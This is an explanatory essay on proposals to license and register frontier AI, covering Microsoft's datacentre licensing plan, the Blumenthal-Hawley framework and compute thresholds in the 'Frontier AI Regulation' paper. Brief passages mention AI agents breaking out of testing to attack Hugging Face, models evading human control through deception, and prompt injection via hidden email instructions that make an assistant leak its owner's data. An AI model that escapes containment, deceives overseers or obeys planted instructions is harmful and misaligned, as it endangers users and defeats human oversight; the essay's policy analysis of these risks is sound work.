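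A customer could try to avoid being reported by splitting a training run between operators. If operators had to report anything above 3 × 10^25 FLOP, two operators that each supplied half of those chips would see about 2.6 × 10^25 and report nothing. Chips training one model have to exchange results constantly, so splitting the job between distant sites makes it slower and more difficult. The regulator could also set a much lower reporting threshold and add up the reports, but it would then receive reports on many harmless projects.

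The blueprint is inconsistent about which activities need a licensed datacentre.

| Part of the blueprint | Training | Testing | Deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chart, entry for models | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Yes |
| Chart, entry for datacentres | Yes | Not mentioned | Yes |
| Main text, on who needs a datacentre licence | Not mentioned | Yes | Yes |

This may be loose drafting, since elsewhere the main text calls datacentres an effective control point for models in development and in use. The difference would still matter in a statute, because a developer could train a model in a building with poor security if training were exempt. An exemption for testing would leave out the stage at which OpenAI's agents broke out and attacked Hugging Face in 2026.

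### Know your cloud, your customer and your content

Microsoft based part of its plan on a banking rule called "know your customer". Banks must verify who their clients are, judge how risky each one is and watch their transactions for signs of crime. Microsoft expanded this rule into three duties, which it called KY3C.

Under "know your cloud", developers could run a highly capable model only in a licensed datacentre. Smith told the Senate that this would make it harder for criminals to corrupt a model by exploiting a weakness in the computers it runs on.

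"Know your customer" would require someone to check who was using a powerful model, at least for sensitive purposes. A company that sold access to a model with advanced knowledge of biology might confirm that a customer was a laboratory, and investigate if the customer's questions turned from vaccines to making a virus more contagious. Blumenthal said that a company that rents out a supercomputer should make sure the customer isn't the Chinese army.

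Who counts as the customer is less obvious in AI than in banking. A student might use a small company's app, which relies on a second company's model running in a third company's datacentre. In his foreword, Smith gave the duty to know the customer to whichever company dealt directly with them. The detailed proposal gave it to the datacentre operator in sensitive cases, and said that who should collect and keep the data needed more thought. The app's maker is best placed to know the student, but it may also have the least money and experience for the job.

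"Know your content" would require labels on some AI-generated material, so that people could tell when a computer had made a video or recording. It has little to do with banking, because banks collect information about their clients for themselves and the authorities, whereas labels inform the public. It also does not depend on licensing, as Senator Mazie Hirono had noted in May.

This scheme is hard to apply to open-source models, because their developers can't choose the datacentres that other people use and have no list of users to check. Smith told the Senate that Congress would have to consider how licensing would affect these models. At the hearing, he said Microsoft was trying to build safety systems into its datacentres that would let open-source models run there without causing harm. Those systems would protect the public from people who ran a model in Microsoft's datacentres, but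 a criminal with a copy of the weights would presumably run the model elsewhere.

### A cloud company asks for licensed clouds

Microsoft had a commercial interest in this proposal, because requiring every highly capable model to run in a licensed datacentre could bring business to the companies best able to get a licence. In the last quarter of 2023, Microsoft had 24% of the world market for cloud infrastructure, second only to Amazon's 31%, according to Synergy Research Group figures reported by Computer Weekly.

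Microsoft wrote in its blueprint that developers would have several licensed datacentre companies to choose from, and that a developer could build its own datacentre if it met the same standards. Smith also told Ossoff that a licence shouldn't be so hard to get that only a few big companies could get one.

This shows that Microsoft was not asking for a legal monopoly, but small operators could still be at a large disadvantage. Suppose that guards, secure buildings and audits cost $50 million a year at any datacentre. An operator with 500,000 chips would pay $100 per chip, while one with 5,000 chips would pay $10,000 per chip, which might be a third of what a top AI chip cost in 2023. Lower standards for small operators would remove the disadvantage, but thieves seeking the weights would then attack them. Protecting weights therefore does some harm to competition, whatever Microsoft's motives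 were.

Under the customer checks, a start-up that rented datacentre space from Microsoft to run a rival to GPT-4 might have to tell Microsoft who its customers were. Congress could forbid a datacentre operator to use this information for its own sales, or have the start-up keep the records and show them only to the regulator, but the blueprint proposed neither measure.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, objected to AI licensing in general. He argued that it could stifle innovation and that stopping unlicensed developers would take "Orwellian" levels of surveillance, according to TIME's *The Debate Is Heating Up Over Who Controls Access to AI*. He also doubted that China and other countries would follow the same rules.

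The further the government goes to close the gaps in Microsoft's plan, the better the charge of surveillance fits. Cloud companies already know who pays them and for how many chips, so requiring them to report their largest users would add little surveillance. Officials would have to watch far more people to find a group that had bought its own chips or was running a stolen model in a private building. Microsoft's plan stopped well short of that, which made it more tolerable but also easier to evade.

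### The Blumenthal-Hawley framework

Two members of the subcommittee that had heard Altman backed the proposal. Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Republican, published a short outline for a law in September 2023. In May, Hawley had complained that industries usually capture their regulators, and had preferred to let people sue AI companies. The outline provided for both an agency and lawsuits, and added strict conflict-of-interest rules for the agency's staff.

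The *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act*, an outline published by the Office of Senator Richard Blumenthal, proposed an "independent oversight body" to register and license companies that develop sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk situations, such as facial recognition. To get a licence, a company would need programmes for managing risk, testing models before deployment, governing its data and reporting incidents. The oversight body could audit applicants and would keep a public database of models and serious failures.

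The senators' proposal would not have licensed datacentres, but it covered some products that Microsoft's plan probably would not have. A facial recognition system, for example, may need little compute and have no general abilities, so it would probably have fallen outside Microsoft's small class of highly capable models. The proposal also explicitly included GPT-4, which Altman had wanted to leave unlicensed. The senators used the phrase "safety brakes" to mean telling people when AI was making decisions about them and letting them ask for a human review. Smith's testimony nevertheless credited them with recognising the need for brakes on AI in power grids.

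The senators and Smith also differed on what the licence would certify. The senators' conditions concerned a company's procedures, so a developer with good programmes might have been able to release several models under one licence. Under Smith's comparison with Boeing, each new model would need its own certificate. Aviation uses both methods: an airline needs a certificate to operate, and every aircraft design needs separate approval. Licensing the company is quicker, but it could let a dangerous model through if the company's usual tests missed the danger.

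Even readers sympathetic to the outline thought it too vague to enforce. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argued that appropriate licensing would first need clearer definitions. The Center for AI Policy's *Strengths of Hawley and Blumenthal's Framework* called for specific criteria in the law, with thresholds that the oversight body could adjust as it learned more.

### The hearing of 12 September 2023

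Smith told the subcommittee that licensing was "indispensable in certain high-risk scenarios" but would not solve every problem. His written testimony was a little more guarded than the blueprint. He wrote that it was "appropriate for Congress to consider" a licensing regime for developers, but he still argued for licensing datacentres, which the senators had left out.

Hawley objected that children as young as 13 could use Bing Chat, and asked Smith to raise the age limit without waiting for a law. Smith would not commit, because he thought an AI tutor could help an eighth-grader with algebra. He said that he wasn't asking for trust and added, "That's why you have a licensing obligation." Hawley pointed out that no such obligation existed. The proposed licence might not have settled their argument, since a model could pass every test for dangerous capabilities and still be unsuitable for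 a 13-year-old to talk to.

William Dally, chief scientist of the chipmaker Nvidia, argued for regulating uses instead of models. He said AI that determines a medical procedure deserves strict rules, while AI that controls a building's temperature does not. He accepted that high-risk sectors might need extra licensing. But he thought it would be hard to control the creation of models, because developers could train them in another country, and the weights of even a very large model would fit on a big USB drive. He dismissed uncontrollable artificial general intelligence as "science fiction".

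Dally also said that no country or company controlled a chokepoint in AI development. If American companies could not sell their chips abroad, he argued, buyers would turn to foreign suppliers, programmers would write software for those suppliers' chips, and the United States would lose its lead. His point about weights is strong, and a serious problem for any licence that applies only at release. His point about chips is weaker, because so much of the world's supply came from a single manufacturer in Taiwan. Nvidia also stood to lose sales if governments decided who could run a large datacentre.

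Smith replied that a company should be willing to turn down sales when customers might abuse its technology. He then suggested using the datacentre licence to control exports. If the government had concerns about a country, it could still let Nvidia send chips there, but only to a licensed datacentre run by a trusted company, which would check its customers and block certain uses. This would be more flexible than a ban and would keep foreign developers dependent on American technology. It would also have created new business for Microsoft, one of the few companies that could run such datacentres around the world.

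The third witness, Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor at Boston University, thought the usual proposals for AI were too weak. He called audits, assessments and certifications "half measures" that are necessary but leave a harmful business model intact. He said companies turn such procedures into box-checking. He wanted Congress to regulate how companies design AI, impose duties of loyalty and care on them, and ban some uses, including emotion recognition and predictive policing.

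Licensing rests on the assumption that a product should be on the market once its maker has met the conditions. Hartzog disagreed in the case of emotion recognition, which he would not have allowed under any conditions. He did not reject the senators' framework, however, and praised it for combining several tools. Although he wanted far more regulation than Thierer, he shared Thierer's fear that an attempt to track every stage of AI development would require unprecedented surveillance and would fail anyway.

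Senator John Kennedy doubted that Congress was ready to write a sensible law and expected it to take "baby steps". Blumenthal had hoped for legislation by the end of 2023, but Congress did not pass any version of the framework.

The two senators tried again in September 2025 with the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. MacKenzie, in *Sen. Hawley Introduces AI Oversight Legislation*, explains that developers would have to submit advanced systems for testing before deployment, to find out whether people could turn them into weapons or lose control of them. The Department of Energy would gather evidence to guide future regulation. According to Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025), the bill covers models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. A developer that skipped the programme would pay $1 million for each day its product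 was in use.

The 2025 bill still defines its threshold by a quantity of compute, two years after Microsoft had hoped to move beyond such a threshold "in short order". The fine might not deter a large company. A product that earns $10 billion a year brings in about $27 million a day, so the penalty would take less than 4% of its revenue. Whether the bill would create a licence depends on whether a developer could still release a model that does badly in the tests. It could if the bill only requires developers to take part, whereas a licensing agency could refuse permission.

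### Microsoft's position in Europe, Japan and later in Washington

Microsoft adapted its blueprint for other governments, and the European edition of 29 June 2023 was softer. The American edition had called for "new regulations and licensing" for highly capable models, but in the European one Smith asked only for "new regulations". He kept the requirement for licensed datacentres where AI controls critical infrastructure. The European Parliament had just voted on its version of the AI Act, which did not require licences for models, so he may have seen no point in asking for a different law.

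Smith returned to licensing near the end of the same document, as part of a voluntary code for the G7 countries. A voluntary code can't make a company get a licence, but Smith wanted the countries that signed it to write its main elements into their own systems. He also hoped they would accept each other's safety certificates, as countries do in aviation, so that an aircraft flying from Brussels to New York does not need a refit halfway across the Atlantic.

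Although Microsoft had softened its wording for Europe, it kept almost the entire American plan for Japan. *A Blueprint for Japan*, which it wrote in the autumn of 2023, again endorsed Altman's call for licensing and a new regulator. Microsoft replaced the FAA with the Japan Civil Aviation Bureau in an example about existing regulators, but repeated the licence conditions nearly word for word. It also kept the mismatch between the chart and the text over training and testing.

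Smith's emphasis had changed by 2025. On 8 May he testified to the Senate Commerce Committee at the hearing where Altman called government approval of new models "disastrous". Smith's written testimony in 2023 was subtitled *Elements of an Effective Legislative Framework to Regulate AI*, but *Winning the AI Race* (Smith, 2025) began with AI's potential to become "the most useful tool for people ever invented" and its importance for how the country would compete.

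In July 2026 Smith again asked for clearer rules. "Everyone is reluctant to say there should be regulation," he told Fortune (2026) at a United Nations summit on AI, but he said the country already had "regulation without transparent or complete rules". The government had recently made Anthropic withdraw two models and pressed OpenAI to limit access to another. Smith complained that businesses couldn't plan without rules.

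A licence with published conditions would address that complaint, but so would a law that required certain tests and left the release decision to the developer. In 2023 Microsoft suggested making compliance with export controls a condition of the datacentre licence, so that an operator would know what the government expected before it took on a powerful model. In 2026, by contrast, the Commerce Department used export-control law to pull Anthropic's models from a market where customers were already using them.

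## The Frontier AI Regulation paper: which models it would cover

OpenAI and Microsoft both wanted to regulate a small number of very capable models, but neither worked out how a regulator would identify them. Anderljung and colleagues took up that question in "Frontier AI Regulation" in July 2023. They called the models "frontier AI", a term California later used in the title of a law. They devoted an appendix to ways of defining the term but did not settle on one.

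A third of the paper's 24 authors had ties to OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft. Jade Leung, Cullen O'Keefe and Miles Brundage worked at OpenAI, Gillian Hadfield listed OpenAI among several affiliations, and Yonadav Shavit contributed as an independent contractor for the company. Joslyn Barnhart and Lewis Ho worked at Google DeepMind, and Eric Horvitz worked at Microsoft. Most of the others came from universities and think tanks.

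Three of the six lead authors, Leung, O'Keefe and Barnhart, were company staff. But some of the 24 authors only gave feedback or attended a workshop on a draft, and the paper includes a notice that authorship does not imply endorsement by the author or an employer, which applies to the lead authors too. The authors did not agree on how to define frontier AI.

### Why these models might need their own rules

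In 2023 many laws and proposals regulated AI according to where people used it, for instance in policing or critical infrastructure. Anderljung and colleagues thought such rules were useful but insufficient, because a frontier model may have unexpected dangerous abilities, its developer can't reliably prevent misuse, and it can spread quickly to people whom no regulator can reach.

A model's overall error rate falls fairly smoothly as developers add compute and data, but particular abilities are less predictable. As language models grew, they rather suddenly became able to unscramble words, do modular arithmetic and answer questions in Farsi. Testers can't check for everything such a model might do, and users keep finding surprises after its release. Years after OpenAI first released GPT-3, one user discovered that the string "solidgoldmagikarp" made it malfunction.

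In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that these jumps came mainly from how researchers scored the tests. If a task has 20 steps and one mistake spoils the result, a model that gets each step right 80% of the time will complete the task in about 1% of attempts, while one that gets each step right 95% of the time will complete it in about 36%. Steady improvement on each step can therefore look like a sudden new ability when testers count only completed tasks.

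Anderljung and colleagues replied that the all-or-nothing score is often the one that matters, as with a self-driving car, which either crashes or doesn't. They added that nobody knows in advance which partial score will predict the final result. This is a good answer when the concern is danger, but the critics' point is still encouraging for regulators, who might be able to predict some abilities by measuring the intermediate steps.

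Misuse is hard to prevent once a model is in use, even when the danger is known. Users keep finding prompts that get around a model's refusals, and an attacker can hide instructions in an email that cause an AI assistant reading it to send the attacker its owner's private data. Many abilities are harmful only in some contexts. For example, a model that can write a company's newsletter can also write propaganda. Developers can also hardly train a model to refuse misuse of an ability that no one has noticed.

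The paper's examples of how quickly AI spreads range from immediately to about two years. About seven months after OpenAI announced GPT-3 in May 2020, DeepMind had developed a stronger model, Gopher. A group of researchers took about two years to reproduce AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, and released their version openly. Stanford researchers took about three months and spent less than $600 to build Alpaca, an attempt to recreate ChatGPT.

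These cases would pose different problems for a regulator. DeepMind was a large company that a licensing agency could easily have found, although it kept Gopher unannounced for a year. The Stanford team could afford to build Alpaca only because it started from Meta's LLaMA and trained it on answers from an OpenAI model, and others had already paid to develop both. "Frontier AI Regulation" concedes that its examples might not be typical and that some of the spread of capabilities was harmless or beneficial. Even so, the examples show why it calls for rules to begin during development, since a regulator that waited for a release might have only months before others had the same ability.

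### Models that "could" be dangerous

The paper defines frontier AI models as "highly capable foundation models that could have dangerous capabilities" serious enough to threaten public safety severely. It gives four examples of such capabilities:

- letting a non-expert design and make new biological or chemical weapons;
- producing highly persuasive disinformation tailored to each person, with little human help;
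- carrying out cyberattacks on an unprecedented scale;
- evading human control through deception.

The definition leaves out narrow models, even dangerous ones. In one experiment, researchers used a drug-discovery program to look for toxic molecules, and it found more than 40,000 candidates, including known chemical weapons. *Frontier AI Regulation* argues that more targeted laws should deal with such programs, because anyone who builds one to find poisons intends the harm or can at least foresee it. The developer of a general model may not know it can do the same thing. A foundation model that someone could adapt for such a narrow purpose would still count as frontier AI.

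The definition covers any model that "could" have dangerous abilities, even if nobody has shown that it does. "Frontier AI Regulation" did not consider any model in use in mid-2023 this dangerous, so GPT-4 would have been exempt, as Altman wanted. But it considered it prudent to assume that the next generation might be. The rules could therefore cover a model that later proves harmless. This is deliberate, because one purpose of the rules is to find out whether a model is dangerous, so they have to apply before anyone knows.

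The word "could" also makes the definition hard to use in court, because almost any large model "could" be dangerous if a one-in-a-million chance is enough. The appendix tightens the wording a little by requiring "good reason to believe" that a model could be dangerous, but it sets no minimum probability. "Frontier AI Regulation" acknowledges that its definition is too imprecise for a law.

If the rules cover development, a developer also has to know whether its model falls under them before there is a model to test. *Frontier AI Regulation* therefore suggested basing the legal definition on the developer's plans, including the data, algorithms and compute it intends to use.

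"Frontier AI Regulation" says that some of its authors preferred a definition that left out danger. They would have defined frontier development as work aimed at new and broad capabilities, perhaps by covering any model trained with more compute than those already deployed. A regulator could apply this definition without first guessing what a model might do.

The weakness of this alternative is that it covers only the leading developer. If one company deploys a model trained with 5 × 10^26 FLOP, every competitor could train up to that level without triggering the rules, even if the first model had turned out to be dangerous. Senator Ossoff raised much the same problem with Brad Smith that September.

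### Ways of drawing the line

A regulator could keep a list of dangerous capabilities and revise it over time. The US Department of Health and Human Services keeps a similar list of dangerous biological agents and toxins, and Congress has told it what to consider when drawing up the list, such as how contagious an agent is and whether treatments exist. Anderljung and colleagues suggested that Congress could similarly require an AI regulator to consider how much harm a capability might do and how likely that harm is.

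Such factors would help prevent what *Frontier AI Regulation* called "regulatory creep", in which officials keep adding to the list until it burdens ordinary AI development. But the estimates would be very contentious, because there is no record of past AI catastrophes from which to calculate the odds. Even with a list of dangerous abilities, someone would still have to predict which planned models will have them, and the paper could point to no rigorous way to do that.

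A law would also need to define a foundation model. It could do so by the breadth of the training data, but although a large collection of web pages is clearly broad and a set of weather records is not, many datasets fall in between. Regulators could instead list certain types of model, or behaviours such as competently answering questions on many subjects. "Frontier AI Regulation" found none of these approaches fully satisfactory.

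The simplest option was a compute threshold, for which "Frontier AI Regulation" gave 10^26 FLOP as an example. Compute is objective and known in advance, and models that use more of it tend to have more abilities. It is also expensive (10^26 FLOP cost roughly $100 million at 2023 prices), so a developer above the threshold can probably afford to comply.

*Frontier AI Regulation* suggested that the threshold could fall over time because algorithms improve, using a formula based on new models' scores on standard tests. It compared this with American laws that adjust dollar amounts for inflation.

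Another possibility was the moving threshold OpenAI had described to the NTIA in June, based on the most capable models already shown to be safe. The paper points out that a new model might use less compute than a safe one and still be more capable because of a better algorithm or data. The regulator would have to tell important differences from trivial ones, using information that companies would rather keep secret.

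A compute threshold also leaves a gap for open models. A developer could stop training below the threshold and publish the weights, and somebody else could continue training until the total exceeded it. As a possible remedy, "Frontier AI Regulation" suggested minimal requirements for open models trained with one or two orders of magnitude less compute, which for a threshold of 10^26 FLOP means starting at 10^25 or 10^24. This option would have been in some tension with the paper's description of open release as potentially "an important public good". A run of 10^24 FLOP cost only about $1 million in 2023, so the requirements could have reached university groups and small companies.

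"Frontier AI Regulation" recommended none of these options definitively, but it was firmer about the need for exemptions. It argued that any definition would probably cover too much, so the law should clearly exempt every model with no reasonable chance of being dangerous. It suggested an initial blanket exemption for models below, "say", 10^26 FLOP. This would leave the regulator to decide about models above that figure, but a dangerous model could escape the rules entirely if the figure were too high. Using the figure as a trigger would instead regulate every foundation model above it, and some harmless models would face unnecessary paperwork if it were too low.

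President Biden's executive order of October 2023 later used the same figure, requiring reports on models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. California's SB 53 also uses 10^26, while the European Union's AI Act presumes that models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP pose "systemic risk".

### What 10^26 FLOP amounts to

Developers can estimate a model's training compute with a short formula:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

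Parameters are roughly the model's weights, and a token is a word or part of a word. For each token in the training text, the computer multiplies a number by each weight and adds the result to a total, which makes two operations per weight. Working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more operations per weight.

A model with a trillion parameters (10^12), trained on 17 trillion tokens (1.7 × 10^13), would slightly exceed the threshold:

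6 × 10^12 × 1.7 × 10^13 = 1.02 × 10^26 FLOP

The formula works well for real models. Meta trained the largest version of Llama 3.1, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so the formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute that tracks AI development, gives the same figure.

A developer that can calculate its compute in advance can plan to stay just below the threshold. If the trillion-parameter model used 16.6 trillion tokens instead of 17 trillion, the total would be 9.96 × 10^25 FLOP. The developer would avoid the rules by giving up about 2% of its training text, with almost no effect on the model's abilities.

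The number of parameters can also be misleading, because many recent models use only a fraction of them for each token. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B has 235 billion parameters but uses 22 billion for each token. Epoch AI estimates its training compute at 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP. Training on the same text would have required more than ten times as much compute if the model had used all its parameters for every token. Two models with the same number of parameters can therefore fall on opposite sides of a compute threshold.

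### What a falling threshold would be in 2026

To lower the threshold each year, a regulator would have to know how quickly developers are reducing the training compute needed for a given level of ability. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, published in February 2026, gives a best guess of a factor of 10 per year, with an 80% range of 2 to 50.

Anson Ho and other researchers found in 2024 that the compute needed to train a language model to a given standard had been halving about every eight months, or falling by a factor of about 2.8 a year, according to MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) looked at models from 2023 to 2025, included the later stages of training, and estimated a factor of 16 to 60 a year.

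If the threshold had started at 10^26 FLOP in July 2023 and fallen at a constant rate, it would have reached these levels three years later:

| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed | Threshold in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, low end | Factor of 2 | 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Ho's 2024 estimate | Factor of 2.8 | 4.4 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Epoch AI, best guess | Factor of 10 | 10^23 FLOP |
| Epoch AI, high end | Factor of 50 | 8 × 10^20 FLOP |

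The highest of these thresholds is more than 15,000 times the lowest, and a range that wide is a poor basis for adjusting a law. The range is wide partly because companies often don't publish their training compute, which leaves researchers with few models to compare. Developers can also tune a model to do well on popular tests, and a regulator's formula that relied on such tests would give them another reason to choose which ones to tune for.

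Even the best guess would greatly widen the scheme. By May 2025, at least 324 models had probably been trained with more than 10^23 FLOP, according to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025). Training at that level would have cost about $100,000 in 2023. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* reports that chip performance per dollar has since risen about 49% a year, which would bring the cost down to roughly $30,000. A rule designed for companies that could spend $100 million would then apply to many people who could not afford legal advice.

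A formula based on progress at the largest companies would also be too strict for many small training runs, because it would exaggerate what someone with 10^23 FLOP can achieve. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, found that the improvements it could identify increased the efficiency of small training runs by a factor of less than 100. Earlier work had estimated a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. Much of the difference seems to come from algorithms that help more as training runs get larger.

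There are also reasons to raise the threshold. Anderljung and colleagues noted that a model might stop being a frontier model as society's defences improved. For example, a model that is good at finding software flaws is less of a threat once companies have fixed the flaws it can find. Epoch AI's projections also suggest that a fixed threshold would soon cover so many models that the regulator would have to raise it or take on a much heavier workload. A single threshold can't adjust both for better algorithms, which reduce the compute that dangerous models need, and for larger budgets, which lead more harmless models to use a lot of it.

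### Models that the threshold would have missed

It is hard to say how many models exceed 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI's latest itemised count, from mid-2025, lists 33 models above 10^25 FLOP and two above 10^26. These two are Grok-3, from Elon Musk's company xAI, at 4.6 × 10^26, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at a speculative 1.5 × 10^26. A later Epoch AI summary lists Grok 4, released in July 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

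The true number is probably higher by now. In May 2025, Epoch AI extrapolated that there would be about 10 notable models above the threshold by 2026, around 30 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Its alternative scenarios for 2027 ranged from 10 models to 80. By August 2026, it had published no compute figure for several of the most capable models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. It labels its estimate for Grok 4 "speculative", which means the figure could be wrong by a factor of 30 in either direction.

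A compute threshold is objective mainly for the developer, which knows how much compute it used. Outsiders often can't tell whether a company has passed the threshold, so the regulator would have to require developers to report their compute use.

A more basic problem appeared in September 2024, when developers began to release "reasoning" models, which work through a question at length before answering. Until then, developers had typically used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text, as for the later training that shapes its behaviour. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that the new methods can reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training. It gives the example of a model that would have cost $200 million to pre-train and now needs only $20 million, plus $2 million for the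 later training.

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, was trained with 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP, which is below the proposed exemption threshold and less than a seventh of Grok 4's training compute. GPT-5 still scored 150 on Epoch's index of general ability, against 147 for Grok 4. The margins of error overlap and both compute figures are speculative, but there is no sign that Grok 4, the model above the threshold, was stronger.

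As a precaution, OpenAI treated GPT-5's reasoning version as if it might help a novice cause severe biological harm. That is almost exactly what Anderljung and colleagues meant by a model that "could" be dangerous, but a blanket exemption below 10^26 FLOP would probably have exempted it. The definition that some of the authors preferred would also have excluded it if that definition counted compute, because Grok 4 and probably GPT-4.5 had already used more compute than GPT-5.

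The gap is wider for some open models. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released the weights of DeepSeek-V4-Pro in April 2026. Epoch AI estimates that training it took 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, just under a tenth of the threshold, and its score was almost the same as GPT-5's. The minimal requirements that the paper suggested as an option for open models could have covered it only if the regulator had started them two orders of magnitude below the threshold instead of one.

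Part of this problem may be temporary. Compute used for reasoning training still counts as training compute, and SB 53 explicitly includes later training in its total. In September 2025, Epoch AI expected developers to expand reasoning training until it made up a large share of total training compute, which would then grow quickly again. But models already released below the threshold would remain below it.

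### Compute spent after training and on other models

A training compute threshold doesn't count the compute a model uses to answer. A reasoning model can often solve harder problems by working on them for longer or by making many attempts and picking the best. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that this could make a model below the threshold as powerful as models above it. Many of these techniques stop helping after a while, however much compute the user adds. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that the European, American and British regimes it compared attached no duties to this use of compute.

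A regulator would struggle to add the two kinds of compute together. The developer knows how long it trained a model, but the compute used for answers depends on thousands of customers who may be unconnected. *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (2025) adds that an AI agent may look up information that another system used a great deal of compute to produce. Some agents also learn as they work, which makes it unclear where training ends.

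*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* suggests a more practical fix with two thresholds. The rules would cover any model above 10^26 FLOP of pre-training, and any model above a lower figure, such as 10^24, whose later training lets it benefit from long reasoning. This would have covered GPT-5, but also many reasoning models that cost far less, including several with open weights, so it loses much of what made 10^26 attractive to Anderljung and colleagues.

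In distillation, a developer trains a small model (the student) on the output of a larger one (the teacher), which raises the question of whether the teacher's training compute counts toward the student's total. According to Epoch AI, DistilBERT, an early distilled language model, kept 97% of its teacher's abilities with 3% of the training compute. If a company uses a teacher trained with 5 × 10^26 FLOP to produce a student trained with 5 × 10^24, the student is far below the threshold by itself but far above it if the teacher's compute is included.

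Counting the teacher model's compute toward the student's total is reasonable when the same company owns both models. It works much less well for a start-up that trains on answers from a competitor's model, as the Stanford team did with Alpaca, because the start-up doesn't know how much compute the competitor used. Rules that apply from the start of training would at least cover the teacher, but rules that apply only at release might cover neither model if the company released the student and kept the teacher for itself.

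The threshold also leaves out the research that comes before a successful training run. Epoch AI estimates that final training runs took about 10% of what OpenAI spent on research computing in 2024, with the rest going to experiments, synthetic data and other work. A competitor that learns which experiments succeeded can skip most of that spending. It may then need less compute than the original developer, on whom the regulator will have based the threshold.

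Anderljung and colleagues recognised that their approach partly depended on advanced models remaining expensive to build. If millions of people could build them, they wrote, governments might do better to regulate how people use the models and to protect against dangerous uses. Advanced models are not yet that easy to build. A training run the size of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's would have cost about $10 million at 2023 prices, which a well-funded start-up could afford but most university laboratories could not. A regulator could still find and watch the developers with that much money, though there would be many more of them than the few companies Anderljung and colleagues had in mind.

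## The Frontier AI Regulation paper: reporting duties and safety standards

*Frontier AI Regulation*, by Anderljung and colleagues, asked in its abstract for "registration and reporting requirements", because a regulator cannot apply rules to a model that it does not know exists. The paper then discussed reporting and proposed safety standards, but it did not describe a register in those passages or in its discussion of enforcement.

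### What the regulator would learn

The paper describes four ways for a government to find out what developers are doing. The government could invite developers to document their models and how they made them, or require this by law. It could audit developers directly or through outside firms. It could protect employees who report dangers to the authorities.

Voluntary disclosure is the easiest of these to start, but also the easiest for a company to stop. Mulani and Whittlestone write in *Proposing a Foundation Model Information-Sharing Regime for the UK* that AI companies used to publish the compute and design of their large models, but OpenAI withheld both for GPT-4, citing competition and safety. A legal duty to disclose would prevent that, but the regulator would still depend on the company's own account unless auditors checked it. Whistleblowers may reveal what managers hide from the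 auditors, but only if someone knows about it and is willing to speak.

Regulators might also need the power to demand documents and visit sites, and companies might have to report accidents above a certain severity.

The reporting duties would give the government information that competitors and foreign spies would like to have. Anderljung and colleagues suggested collecting only what is clearly necessary, setting rules for how long to keep it, and letting only a few officials see it. These precautions are sensible, but a regulator that holds less information has less to check a company's claims against.

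The paper leaves out most of what a company would need to know to comply. It does not specify whether the developer or its datacentre must file, whether the deadline falls before training or before release, what the filing must contain, or which agency would receive it. The closest thing to a register in the paper is an existing American one for dangerous pathogens and toxins, which Anderljung and colleagues cite as a precedent for licensing development. Most people who hold these pathogens or toxins must register with the government, follow handling rules and submit to inspections.

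### Designs for a register

Gillian Hadfield, one of the paper's authors, published a more definite plan the same month with Cuéllar and O’Reilly, *It’s Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (2023). They wanted to set the threshold for registration near and slightly above GPT-4's capabilities. Developers would describe their training methods and the finished model, but would not hand over the model or its data. A secure office in the Department of Commerce, Energy or Homeland Security could run the registry at first. Hadfield and her co-authors thought existing laws, such as export controls, might let the government begin without waiting for Congress.

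The ban on using unregistered models would take little effort to enforce, because customers would have a reason to ask for proof of registration. It would not help with a company that trained a model only for its own use, which would have no customers.

The proposal set no filing deadline, so a developer could presumably have waited until just before release. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024), a fuller version that Hadfield co-wrote a year later, made this explicit. It would have required registration before public deployment, and then a check of the entry twice a year. Officials might therefore not have learned of a model until months after it could first have been stolen.

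Two groups that advised the White House in July 2023 wanted the government to receive information earlier. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2023) recommended that developers report every training run above a certain size, in *National Priorities for Artificial Intelligence*, a submission from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) in Oxford. They suggested starting with a voluntary pilot, for which Mulani and Whittlestone had already drawn up a plan in Britain. A developer would send the government a "training run report", ideally at least a month before training and again a month before deployment. Whittlestone was one of the six lead authors of *Frontier AI Regulation*.

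Fist, Depp and Withers (2023) wrote *Response to OSTP "National Priorities for Artificial Intelligence Request for Information"* for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington. They proposed that the government track datacentres capable of training frontier models efficiently, and require those datacentres to check who was using large amounts of compute. Their suggested threshold for the next generation of models was 10^27 "bit operations", a unit from export-control law equal to the number of operations multiplied by the number of bits each one handles. For a model trained with 16-bit numbers, that is about 6 × 10^25 FLOP, a little below the 10^26 in the July paper.

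### A specimen entry

The example entry below describes an invented company and model. The filing dates and most of the technical details follow Mulani and Whittlestone. The parts on model size, data and capabilities also draw on Hadfield's registry, and the parts on contacts and security draw on its 2024 version.

| Item | First filing, 1 February 2024 | Update, 1 September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Example Labs, with a named officer to contact | No change |
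| Model | Example-2, planned at 1 trillion parameters | Completed as planned |
| Training data | 17 trillion tokens of web text, licensed books and code | No change |
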